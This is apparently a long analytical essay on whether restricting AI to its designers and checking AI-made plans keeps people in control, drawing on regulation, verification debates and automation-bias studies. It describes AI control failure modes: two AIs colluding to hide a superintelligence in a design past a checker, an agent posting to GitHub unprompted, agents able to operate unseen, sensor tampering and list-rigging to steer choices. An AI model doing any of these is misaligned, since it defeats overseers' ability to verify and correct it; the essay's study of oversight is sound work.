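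Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. If its engineers had eight times as much code to review as in 2024 but the same total time, they would have an eighth of the time for each line. The company now also has Claude check proposed changes before they merge, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These checks are useful, but they make Claude part of the check on its own work.

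Anthropic also says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, whereas pausing alone would mostly change who was ahead. Restricting each system to its designers wouldn't remove the pressure to keep up with competitors, because the designers are the people competing.

### Restricted access in practice

Companies already keep new models to themselves for a while. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it. Internal access is broader than designers-only access, because a company may also use the model in its legal or personnel department, where staff may know no more than a customer about how it works.

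The best-known restricted release of 2026 extended access beyond the model's designers. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* (2026), reported that Anthropic had called its Mythos model too powerful for public release. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, then let selected outside organizations use it to look for security flaws in an effort called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and the bottleneck shifted from finding them to patching them. Limiting access seems to have kept a dangerous capability away from most attackers, while the model still created a great deal of work for people who had never used it.

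Governments can also restrict access by nationality. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department cited national security in 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A user's nationality has little to do with whether they understand the system or mean well.

None of these restrictions requires a system to leave action to people. The OpenAI model that posted on GitHub was available only to a limited group inside the company, but it was an agent. A tool AI that could only display a report couldn't have made the post, however many people had access to it. Restricting access to a system and making it a tool AI are therefore separate safeguards, and a company can adopt either without the other. The distinction also matters because agents inside four leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating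 without human knowledge, according to the *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, which evaluates AI models.

In 2011 Karnofsky predicted that people would not connect software to something that acts until they were very confident it was safe. OpenAI instead let its model act under supervision and used the failures to make the model safer. That may be a sensible way to learn about an agent, but it means OpenAI partly substituted limited access for the confidence Karnofsky expected.

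### Rules on internal use

Karnofsky's condition requires checks by other people. If only the designers use a system, the law is one way to provide those checks. Kwon and Casper compared how three sets of rules and one American bill treated internal use as of January 2026.

| Rules | Coverage of internal use | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Probably covered, but unsettled | A general description of the company's safety process and reports of serious incidents; detailed model reports only for models on the market |
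| California's SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use | Confidential summaries every quarter; incident reports, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | Confidential summaries every quarter; incident reports, usually within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on deploying without complying applies only to systems that leave the company | Code, training data and model weights on request |

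The European rules are hard to apply because lawmakers wrote them largely with products in mind. The Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include internal use. It exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover a system that speeds up the development of commercial models, but Pistillo treats the whole matter as open. If the exemption did cover such work, the Act wouldn't apply to the use that Tallinn expected developers to find most tempting.

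The California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use. They require developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Kwon and Casper note that it might refer to how long or how often people use the model, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how much they rely on its outputs. For a tool AI, these measures could conflict. A company might ask a planner only one question a month but base a year's research on the answer, which would be heavy reliance despite infrequent use.

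Designers who keep improving a model can also end up with something quite different from the one they assessed. Kwon and Casper point out that companies largely decide for themselves which changes are big enough to report. A team could retrain its model every day for two months without reporting anything if it considered each change minor. The ability to make quick repairs is one of the best reasons for restricting a system to its designers, but it also makes the system harder for outsiders to follow.

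The quarterly summaries are a weak form of the checks Karnofsky had in mind. Regulators in California and New York get the company's conclusions without the underlying test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to verify those conclusions, though California protects some employees who report dangers. The federal bill would let regulators demand much more, but they would first have to know that a company had a system worth asking about. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear plants in the United States, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

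All of these rules focus on catastrophic or systemic risks and serious incidents. If a plan worked as promised but left its users dependent on the system for the next plan, the company would probably have no incident to report.

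## Can designers check a plan they could not have made?

Designers who keep a planner to themselves take on most of the work of verifying its plans. Verifying a plan means judging it on grounds that don't depend on the system's own account of it. A manager can verify a plan for a new layout by trying it in one warehouse and timing the deliveries, but not by reading the program's explanation and finding it convincing.

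Yudkowsky doubted in 2012 that explanations would help much. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he imagined asking Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, why a player should move a pawn. The full answer would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that the program rates with a formula. He also imagined an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence because the protein it codes for will cure cancer. People couldn't tell from the sequence whether the protein would even fold into the right shape, so they would have to trust the answer without checking it.

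But people can sometimes check an answer without understanding the reasons for it. A player can try the pawn move in practice games, and a laboratory can make the protein, measure its shape and test it on tumor cells. Those laboratory tests don't show what the protein would do to a patient over ten years, though.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Yudkowsky took a harder line in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that people can't tell from an AGI's output whether it will turn out well, because the output takes effect in a world they only partly understand. A plan that people couldn't have made also relies on at least one fact they don't know, which is that its actions will get the desired result. He concluded that they therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything else those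 actions will do. People could foresee all the effects of an AI's plans only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that domain.

His example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw a correct design for one wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then.

Yet that person could feel the cold air from a working machine within minutes. A quick test like this can confirm the effect people asked for but miss effects they didn't think of. It would not reveal, for example, that many twentieth-century air conditioners contained gases that damage the ozone layer when they leak. Chemists worked this out only in the 1970s, after decades of use.

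Nobody can foresee all the effects of a human plan either. Designers need something more limited, such as good reason to believe that a plan won't do any of the things they most fear.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, disputed Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify an AI's most important proposals. He thought the claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In research and development, he wrote, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

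Asked for examples, Christiano said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one. He also said it is much easier to test a computer chip than to build it, and to confirm that general relativity explains what astronomers already see than to invent the theory. He attached conditions to some of his examples, such as that someone checking software should be able to run it, get clear explanations of how it works, and have good tests for it.

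He also considered a manufacturer that only wants its chips to look useful. He thought it would typically end up making useful chips, since that is easier than making bad chips that pass for good ones. In his view, recognizing an argument against a fake is also easier than designing the fake.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth claims that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that clearly made his life worse and was worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house to replace it, but the buyer feels only the cold air from the front. Wentworth expects people to miss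 flaws in the same way if they hand safety research to AI systems, because they don't know what to pay attention to.

One reader pointed out that it is still much easier to tell that a chair is comfortable by sitting in it than to make one. Wentworth replied that his neck had often got sore at a desk because the chair and screen held it at an awkward angle. He had adjusted his position without noticing, and worked out the cause only after his neck hurt.

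Other readers objected that Wentworth was attacking a different claim. Christiano had said that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even if checking is hard. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against Christiano's claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaw. Wentworth answered that, with AI, people's survival may depend on a system having a single property. If they can't tell whether it has that property, they can't safely delegate the work, however many other properties they can check.

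Both points are right, but they matter for different decisions. Christiano's comparison helps a company decide whether it will gain by asking a tool AI for warehouse plans, because the company, like a shopper, can benefit overall even if it misses some flaws. If one bad plan could ruin the company, it needs to know how often its check misses the kind of flaw that would do so, and knowing that the plan is harder to write than to check doesn't help with that.

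Mathematics doesn't seem to settle whether plans are easier to check than to make when people can't state the goals exactly, though some people think it supports Christiano. They point to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, as it can a completed Sudoku grid. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. But a comment under Wentworth's post points out that NP contains only problems with easily checked solutions, so it can't show that most problems are like this. Choosing the refrigerator that best serves someone's long-term values isn't in NP, because nobody can write down the test. Another reader replied that this is because the question isn't a formal problem at all. That seems correct, and it means that results about NP don't apply to plans with goals like this one.

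### Four ways to check a plan

Most of Christiano's examples are things people can test before relying on them, while Yudkowsky mostly had in mind drastic plans that people could carry out only once. It therefore helps to sort plans by how people can check them.

| Way of checking | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A theorem whose proof a computer has checked | The formal statement may leave out something people care about |
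| Cheap test | A faster way to train a small network | Ordinary use may not trigger the flaw |
| Staged trial | A new cancer drug | Rare or slow harms may not appear in time |
| Carrying it out | A new cooking fat that millions will eat for decades | People learn of the harm only after it happens |

A formal proof gives the most certainty, but only about the statement it proves. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about using proofs to guarantee that AI is safe, argues that such a guarantee needs a model of the world, and that someone must show the model matches reality closely enough. For example, engineers might prove that the town's stone bridge will bear a certain load. The proof is only as good as their equations for stone and wind, and it doesn't cover the two-year road closure unless someone thought to include it in the specification.

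Anyone can check a solution to a Rubik's Cube by making the moves, however hard the solution was to find. The method for setting the learning rate that OpenAI's model leaked on GitHub was also easy to test, because other contestants could run it and count the training steps. Tests work less well when a flaw appears only under special conditions. A company that pays a contractor for a large piece of code can see that the program does its job, but a security hole has no visible effect until an attacker finds it.

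A staged trial tests a plan on a few people first and expands to more only if it goes well. Drug developers test a drug on cells, then animals, then a few volunteers, then thousands of patients. The size of each stage limits which harms it can detect. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000, a trial with 100 patients has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and a trial with 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance. Adding patients doesn't help detect a reaction that takes 20 years to develop unless the trial also runs that long.

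A company could quickly learn whether a new layout speeds up deliveries by trying it in one warehouse first. But the trial might not reveal dependence on the planner, because trained staff from the other warehouses could help if something went wrong. The company would lose that help only after reorganizing every warehouse.

Some harms appear only after people have carried out the plan at full scale. A reader of Wentworth's post listed technologies that looked good until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, and added that the problems sometimes took decades to discover. Cooks used hydrogenated oils for most of a century, and were satisfied with them, before researchers established that the trans fats in them contribute to heart disease.

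Christiano acknowledges this kind of case in a footnote to his reply, where he lists difficulties he takes seriously. One is that many bad actions have no consequences that people can recognize for years, and by then, he writes, the world may be too complex for people to judge whether the consequences are good. He also allows that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on in ways they couldn't recognize "even if they spent a very long time examining proposed actions". So he and Yudkowsky agree that inspection sometimes fails, but they disagree about how many of the useful plans it fails on.

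A single plan usually needs several kinds of checking. For the cancer protein, a laboratory can cheaply measure the shape, but only a staged trial can show whether it shrinks tumors, and nobody will know its lifetime effects until some patients have lived out their lives. Designers could therefore check part of Yudkowsky's example, but they would have to decide whether the part they can't check could do enough damage to matter.

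### Trying again after a rejection

Designers who reject a plan will usually ask for another, and these repeated attempts can undo much of the benefit of a good reviewer. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 percent of flawed plans, independently each time, and a planner submits 20 drafts that are all flawed. The reviewer catches every one with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so there is about an 88 percent chance that at least one passes. With only five flawed drafts, that chance is still about 41 percent.

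A second reviewer who also misses 10 percent of flawed plans, independently of the first, would lower the figure for 20 drafts to 18 percent. A single reviewer could lower it to 10 percent only by missing no more than about one flawed plan in 200.

These figures assume that the planner never produces a sound draft. If it does, the sound draft may pass first and end the process. Let *s* be the share of drafts that are sound, and suppose the reviewer passes all of these. The chance that the first plan to pass is flawed is then

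0.1 × (1 − *s*) / [0.1 × (1 − *s*) + *s*].

If half the drafts are sound, about 9 percent of the drafts the reviewer approves are unsound. If only one draft in 20 is sound, the same reviewer's approvals are 66 percent unsound. Wentworth's claim that most plans on the list of cancer cures are useless or harmful therefore matters even if Christiano is right about checking. A reviewer good enough for easy tasks may be nearly useless for a task where sound plans are rare.

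Reviewers' mistakes also aren't independent in practice. A reviewer who reliably notices a flaw will notice it in all 20 drafts, so resubmitting doesn't help the planner. But a reviewer who never thinks about dependence will pass the first plan that creates it, and this problem gets worse if the planner learns from the rejections. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people who rate AI outputs make regular, predictable errors, and that a system trained on their ratings will learn the errors too. Training then moves later drafts toward whatever the reviewer misses, so they are no longer random draws. Christiano's footnote lists the same problem.

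Designers can limit the number of drafts, or refuse to tell the planner why they rejected one. But without that feedback, the planner can't correct honest mistakes either.

### Expert review

Mathematics is a good example of how much the method of checking matters. Suppose an AI system produces 700 manuscripts, and 300 of them include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

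If a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, but they don't have to look for gaps in the argument. Someone has to read the other 400 manuscripts in full, which would take one specialist about 15 years at two weeks each. Careful readers can also miss errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that no neighboring regions match, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw, which was an honest mistake.

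Machine learning research has no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a finding is interesting or an experiment was well designed. Christiano thought that recognizing a good paper is still easier than writing one, but that judging one takes more data than a paper usually contains. Reviewers can get that data by inspecting the code or having someone else repeat the experiment.

A reviewer who has worked on the same question knows what a good answer might look like and where the difficulties are. Designers checking a plan they couldn't have made don't have this advantage. It is also easier to reject work that is plainly inadequate than to catch a hidden flaw in work that looks impressive.

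### Plans that people can read

One way to make plans easier to check is to build systems whose reasoning people can follow, as a commenter on *Tools versus agents* suggested in 2012. The commenter noted that many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read, and that developers could debug them by looking at it. Even a system modeled on the brain might have an inner monologue that people could record. If the system thought too fast for people to follow, they could monitor a weaker system that monitored a stronger one, and so on.

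Another reader gave spam filters as an example of software whose workings people understand, even though they can't interpret every number in it. A third replied that most methods then in use were more opaque. That description turned out to fit language models better, since they consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. *AGI Ruin* lists this as a reason for pessimism. Christiano agreed that interpreting such models is hard, but thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably gloomy about how far research could get.

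Language models now write out something like an inner monologue, which makes the 2012 suggestion look more practical than it did then. But the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, as Williams and colleagues warned about the models they had trained to please users.

Armstrong's worry about summaries also applies to the chain. In his original post, he called the ability to summarize "nearly the entirety of the problem". Each system in the chain has to give the next one a simpler account of what it has seen. The people at the end must judge whether the last account left out anything important, which is the same problem they had with the planner's summary. Training the systems on small problems with known answers might help, but Armstrong didn't think this guaranteed accurate summaries of plans that would affect the whole future.

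Losses can also add up along the chain. If each of five monitors passes on 90 percent of the flaws that reach it, people will hear about only 59 percent of the flaws that reached the first monitor.

People could still compare parts of a summary with the plan itself. Armstrong expected little from such spot checks, and a simple calculation supports him when flaws are rare. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and people check 50 at random. If careless work has left 100 bad steps, they will almost certainly find at least one, but if there is only one bad step and it is well hidden, they have at most a 5 percent chance of finding it.

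If designers required plans to be understandable, the program would again be scoring the effect of showing a plan to its reader, because understanding is a reaction in the reader. Designers could avoid this by restricting the program to short plans in a simple format, since the score would then depend only on the text, but this would also rule out many good plans.

### Directing people to the flaw

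A reviewer who would never find the one bad step among 1,000 may recognize it immediately when someone points to it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike applies this to code. People are bad at finding bugs, but if a language model names a line and an input that makes it fail, they can check whether the complaint is correct. They don't have to trust the model, because a false complaint only wastes some of their time.

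This could also help solve the problem of volume. *LLM verification* (2025) suggests that language models may be better at judging work than producing it, in which case checking work would get easier as producing it does. According to the essay, this should help people without credentials show that their work is good. But a company's strategy is surely more like economics than mathematics or machine learning, and work in subjects like economics has historically been much harder to check, according to the same essay.

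Debate extends the idea by having two AI systems argue in front of a person. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a complicated answer rests on a tree of smaller questions. The debaters follow one path down the tree until they reach something a person can check.

For example, suppose the claim that a plan is safe depends on ten smaller claims, each of those depends on ten more, and each of those depends on another ten, so there are 1,000 claims at the bottom. One system defends the plan, and at each level the other, the critic, picks the claim it doubts most. After three picks, the person has one claim to check. If the critic can always find a false claim when there is one, the defender can't win by hiding it among the other 999, so the person learns something about the whole argument by checking that one claim.

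*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on this research, describes the ambitious goal that people should be able to trace any answer they rely on back to a case where a person fully understood why something was correct. Yudkowsky would reply that plans this easy to understand must be weak. But his air-conditioner example concerns someone who sees only the design. With a good teacher and enough time, a person from the thirteenth century could presumably learn the physics, and debate is partly a way to find out which piece of physics they need. Debate won't help designers who have a week to check a plan that would take them years to understand.

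Yudkowsky also objects that the two systems might cooperate. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines that an AI that secretly wants staples designs a nanosystem, and another that secretly wants paperclips checks the design. The designer could hide code in the design for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker would see this and approve, and the people relying on the checker would not know.

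Christiano thought that early systems would be too messy to make such deals by reading each other's code. He also argued that people don't need to rely on the checker's motives, because they can train it by searching for a system that raises convincing objections to other systems' proposals. He doubted that persuasion would defeat the method, since AI developers will put much more effort into making systems good at research than at manipulating people. His reply is persuasive for systems not far beyond human ability. But it requires people to reward objections for being right, which they can do reliably only when they can check them.

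Experiments on debate have mostly used questions with known answers, so researchers can measure how often judges are right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories the judges weren't allowed to read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers and could quote passages, which software checked against the text. Judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor the debate.

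The judges did well without being able to find the answer themselves, and designers would need to do the same. But the judges still got about one question in eight wrong, and the story always contained the evidence. If a plan's main effects will appear in 30 years, the debaters have no passage to quote about them.

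## When do designers merely carry out what the system chose?

An actuator is a part that carries out a controller's output without checking it. When a thermostat sends a signal, for example, a valve lets hot water into the radiator, and it would open on the same signal from a faulty thermostat. Critics of tool AI suspect that designers who carry out a plan they can't check are in much the same position as the valve.

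A person is an actuator for a given flaw if they would act the same whether or not the plan had it. To test this, researchers could give designers pairs of plans that differ only in whether they have the flaw, then subtract the percentage of flawed plans the designers accept from the percentage of sound ones. Suppose designers accept 95 percent of sound plans. If they also accept 90 percent of flawed ones, the gap is 5 points and they are close to being an actuator. If they accept only 20 percent of flawed ones, the gap is 75 points and they are a real check. The gap is only an illustrative measure of oversight, although statisticians use the same subtraction, called Youden's index, to rate medical tests.

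The gap depends little on how hard people think or how often they say no. A designer who studies every plan for a week but never considers dependence has a gap of zero for dependence, and so does one who rejects half of all plans by tossing a coin. A manager can even do worse than an actuator. Plans that skip staff training look cheaper, so the manager might accept 95 percent of the plans that create dependence and only 85 percent of the others, adding to the tilt that the ranking already produced.

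Designers can reliably catch one kind of flaw and still carry out plans that contain another. The same person might nearly always catch a bug that crashes a program, yet almost never notice that a plan ties the company to one supplier for a decade. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a similar range among AI code reviewers. In one experiment, the bugs violated only a convention of the program's field, such as dividing an insurance premium by 365 days even in leap years. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on how obscure the convention was. The experiment used only five short programs, but it suggests that testing reviewers only on the flaws that are easiest to plant can be misleading.

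### Doctors given flawed advice

Much of the experimental evidence about people comes from medicine, where researchers can plant a wrong answer in a case whose right answer they know. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians (59 of them nurses) 21 fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted about 84 percent of the correct ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of about 34 points. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but often accepted them despite their doubts.

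Most of these participants were nurses judging diagnoses that a physician would normally make, and about half of the advice was wrong, which is unusual for a product people choose to use. But they learned after every case whether they had decided correctly, and designers would rarely get feedback on a plan that quickly.

In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*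 reports an average diagnostic reasoning score of 84.9 percent with the error-free advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice. Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases with the error-free advice and 76.1 percent with the flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, though the advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, physicians still got the diagnosis right in about 62 percent of the cases with flawed advice. The errors made their diagnoses substantially less accurate, but the physicians were far from copying all the advice they read. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

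Expertise gives people some protection against following a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Designers could go through a similar sequence if a planner did well on easy requests before they gave it a hard one.

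People can also judge a case correctly and still follow bad advice about what to do. In a simulation described in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast images and then chose how to manage each patient. When they classified an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate 19.4 percent of the time. A designer who notices a problem in a plan might likewise approve the plan.

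Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which physicians' notes were nearly indistinguishable whether or not their patients had used a chatbot. The physicians apparently didn't copy the chatbot's assessments. But the trial only compared having the chatbot with not having it, so it doesn't show what they would have done with bad advice.

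### Persuasion and delegation

A planner's report could include arguments for the plan, and AI was more persuasive than human experts in studies reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later study, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

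The AI was instructed to persuade online survey participants, and the debaters were its competitors, so the result doesn't show that debaters are easy to persuade. A planner that ranks warehouses by speed has no instructions to persuade anyone, although training on users' approval could teach it similar habits.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when their partner had made things up. This result matters more for designers. Suppose they accept 90 percent of sound plans and 50 percent of flawed ones, and persuasive reports then halve their refusals of both. They now accept 95 percent of sound plans and 75 percent of flawed ones, so the gap has fallen from 40 points to 20, though they may feel better informed than before.

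Some people already let a chatbot decide what they do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025, by signs that they could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages and got exact wording, emojis and instructions on when to send them. They appeared to send the messages almost unchanged and then came back for the next one. Some users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

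Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

The software figure does not prove that developers stay in charge, because Sharma and colleagues measured whether people hand over decisions that involve their values. Their scale gives purely technical help the lowest rating for distorted action. A developer who pasted in a thousand lines of code without reading them could therefore get the lowest rating while putting every bug in the code into effect.

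### How much of this applies to designers?

None of these studies tested the people who built the system. Designers know the system better than most users do, can run experiments on it and may have weeks to decide, so they should show a larger gap than a nurse with a fictional patient. But the plans designers most need help with are harder to check than a diagnosis. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to AI as its output gets harder to verify.

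The nearest evidence is about software developers who use AI but didn't build it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who work with coding agents, which write code and ask permission for actions such as running a command or reading a file. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The answers are self-reported, and many of the approved actions were probably harmless, so the survey can't measure the developers' gap. But it suggests that a person can carefully check an agent's code and still be close to an actuator for what the agent does while writing it.

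Developers may also accept suggestions out of habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analyzed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. It used such patterns to predict, before a suggestion appeared on the screen, whether the developer would accept it. This would be worrying if the developers were accepting suggestions out of habit, but some may work on projects where the suggestions are better.

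Better explanations might not help much. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports an experiment with 34 participants in which fuller explanations increased trust in an AI code reviewer, but trust didn't correlate with whether people followed its recommendation. The paper notes that testing whether explanations help people catch bad recommendations would require an experiment with both correct and flawed recommendations. A 2026 controlled experiment by Singh and colleagues, cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), examined how a change's complexity and origin affect code reviewers' decisions, but it also concerns code rather than strategic plans.

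A company could measure the gap in its own staff by adapting the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026). That study asked students to accept or reject four sound and four flawed AI suggestions about their research proposals. Half the students also had to justify each decision in writing. A company could plant flaws in real plans and stop the experiment before anyone carried out the flawed plans. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them.

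A company that tests its designers by planting flaws can only plant flaws that someone there has thought of. Designers who catch 80 percent of these would probably catch a smaller share of the flaws that nobody at the company knows to look for. The test is therefore better at showing that designers merely carry out what the system chose than at ruling it out.

### Choosing from the system's list

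Even designers with a gap of 100 points choose only among the plans they see. When the warehouse program narrows 1,000 plans to ten, it contributes about 6.6 bits of selection. The managers add about 3.3 bits when they pick one of the ten. The program therefore does two-thirds of the selecting, measured in bits, but this doesn't mean that its share matters twice as much as the managers'.

Political scientists study a similar problem, which they call agenda control. Suppose most voters want a school budget of $50 million, but the budget will be $20 million if they reject the proposal on the ballot. A school board that wants to spend as much as possible can propose just under $80 million and win, because that is slightly closer to what the voters want than $20 million is. The voters fully understand the proposal and vote in their own interest, yet the budget is nearly $30 million larger than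 they wanted.

The board's power depends on how bad the alternative is. If rejecting the proposal would leave a budget of $45 million, the board could get no more than about $55 million. The same applies when a company uses a planner. Managers who could write a decent plan themselves can turn down a mediocre one. But if earlier plans have left them unable to run the warehouses alone, they may have to accept nearly anything, even when they see exactly what is wrong with it.

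The board wants a large budget and knows how the voters will react. A planner is in the same position only if it evaluates the effects of showing people its plans. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* reasoned that such a program would have to judge each plan in light of the other plans on the list. It could then make people more likely to choose one plan by listing it among worse ones.

Designers do have some say in which plans get onto the list. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start supervising coding agents while they are still configuring them and planning the work. Designers can also add their own plans to the list, or ask for the best plan of each of several kinds. If no good plan appears, they can adjust the program and try again, as Armstrong suggested, provided they know roughly what a good plan looks like.

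### Refusing, waiting and stopping

Unlike a valve, designers can turn a plan down, put it off, ask for another, consult a competitor's system or stop halfway. Defenders of tool AI can reasonably say that these options give people far more control than a test of a single decision would suggest. People can use some of these options without understanding the plan.

| Check | What people need to know | Main cost |
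|---|---|---|
| Refuse | What type of plan it is | Good plans of the same type |
| Wait | Nothing about the plan, if the worry is persuasion | Time, and perhaps a lead over competitors |
| Ask again with new constraints | What to rule out | Plans that do less well on the original request |
| Consult a rival's system | Whether the two systems tend to make different mistakes | False alarms, and showing the plan to a competitor |
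| Stop midway | What the harm would look like when it starts | Slower progress, and sometimes a half-finished mess |

Designers can refuse every plan that is irreversible or that changes the planner itself, even if they don't follow the reasoning behind the plan. A company that mostly wants better warehouses loses little by this rule, but someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that only drastic plans are worth having loses a great deal. Refusing plans at random cuts the benefits and harms by the same proportion, so it helps only if the average plan does more harm than good.

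Waiting seems to weaken persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months, but the charity had already received the original donations. A delay therefore helps only if it comes before people act. Designers who talk to the system every day might also hear the same arguments again, and few companies with competitors would wait ten months.

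An easier precaution is to limit how much and how quickly the system can write. The AI in these experiments averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and made it take as long as a person, it did no better than elite debaters who had practiced against it. Designers could impose these limits without knowing which of the system's claims were false. But they would get less information about the plan, and the system could still sway them, since the debaters were themselves quite persuasive.

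The managers can ask again with new constraints, as in Karnofsky's 2011 design. This takes less understanding than writing a plan, but they still have to think of dependence before they can rule it out. If they don't, an idea from Tallinn's emails with Karnofsky could help. Tallinn thought a safe optimizer would have to be "parameter-sufficing", which means stopping at a result that is good enough. If the managers asked for any plan that works and picked one of the 1,000 at random, they would avoid the bias toward dependence that comes from ranking by speed, but they would lose most of the extra speed. They would also be no safer if Wentworth is right that most workable plans for hard tasks are harmful.

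A second opinion can help people who don't know where an AI's recommendation is flawed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with AI recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three language models from other families, and a note about ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. It is unclear how much of this came from the ratings, because the same group also saw the note. The planted errors were also ones that other models had a fair chance of spotting. If every company restricted its best system to its own designers, nobody could get a second opinion from a competitor's best system.

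Stopping midway is the most useful of these checks for ordinary plans. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 11 preferred to check in at key milestones and 13 worried about subtle bugs that get past review. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often said they would give agents more freedom if they could limit, observe or undo what the agents did.

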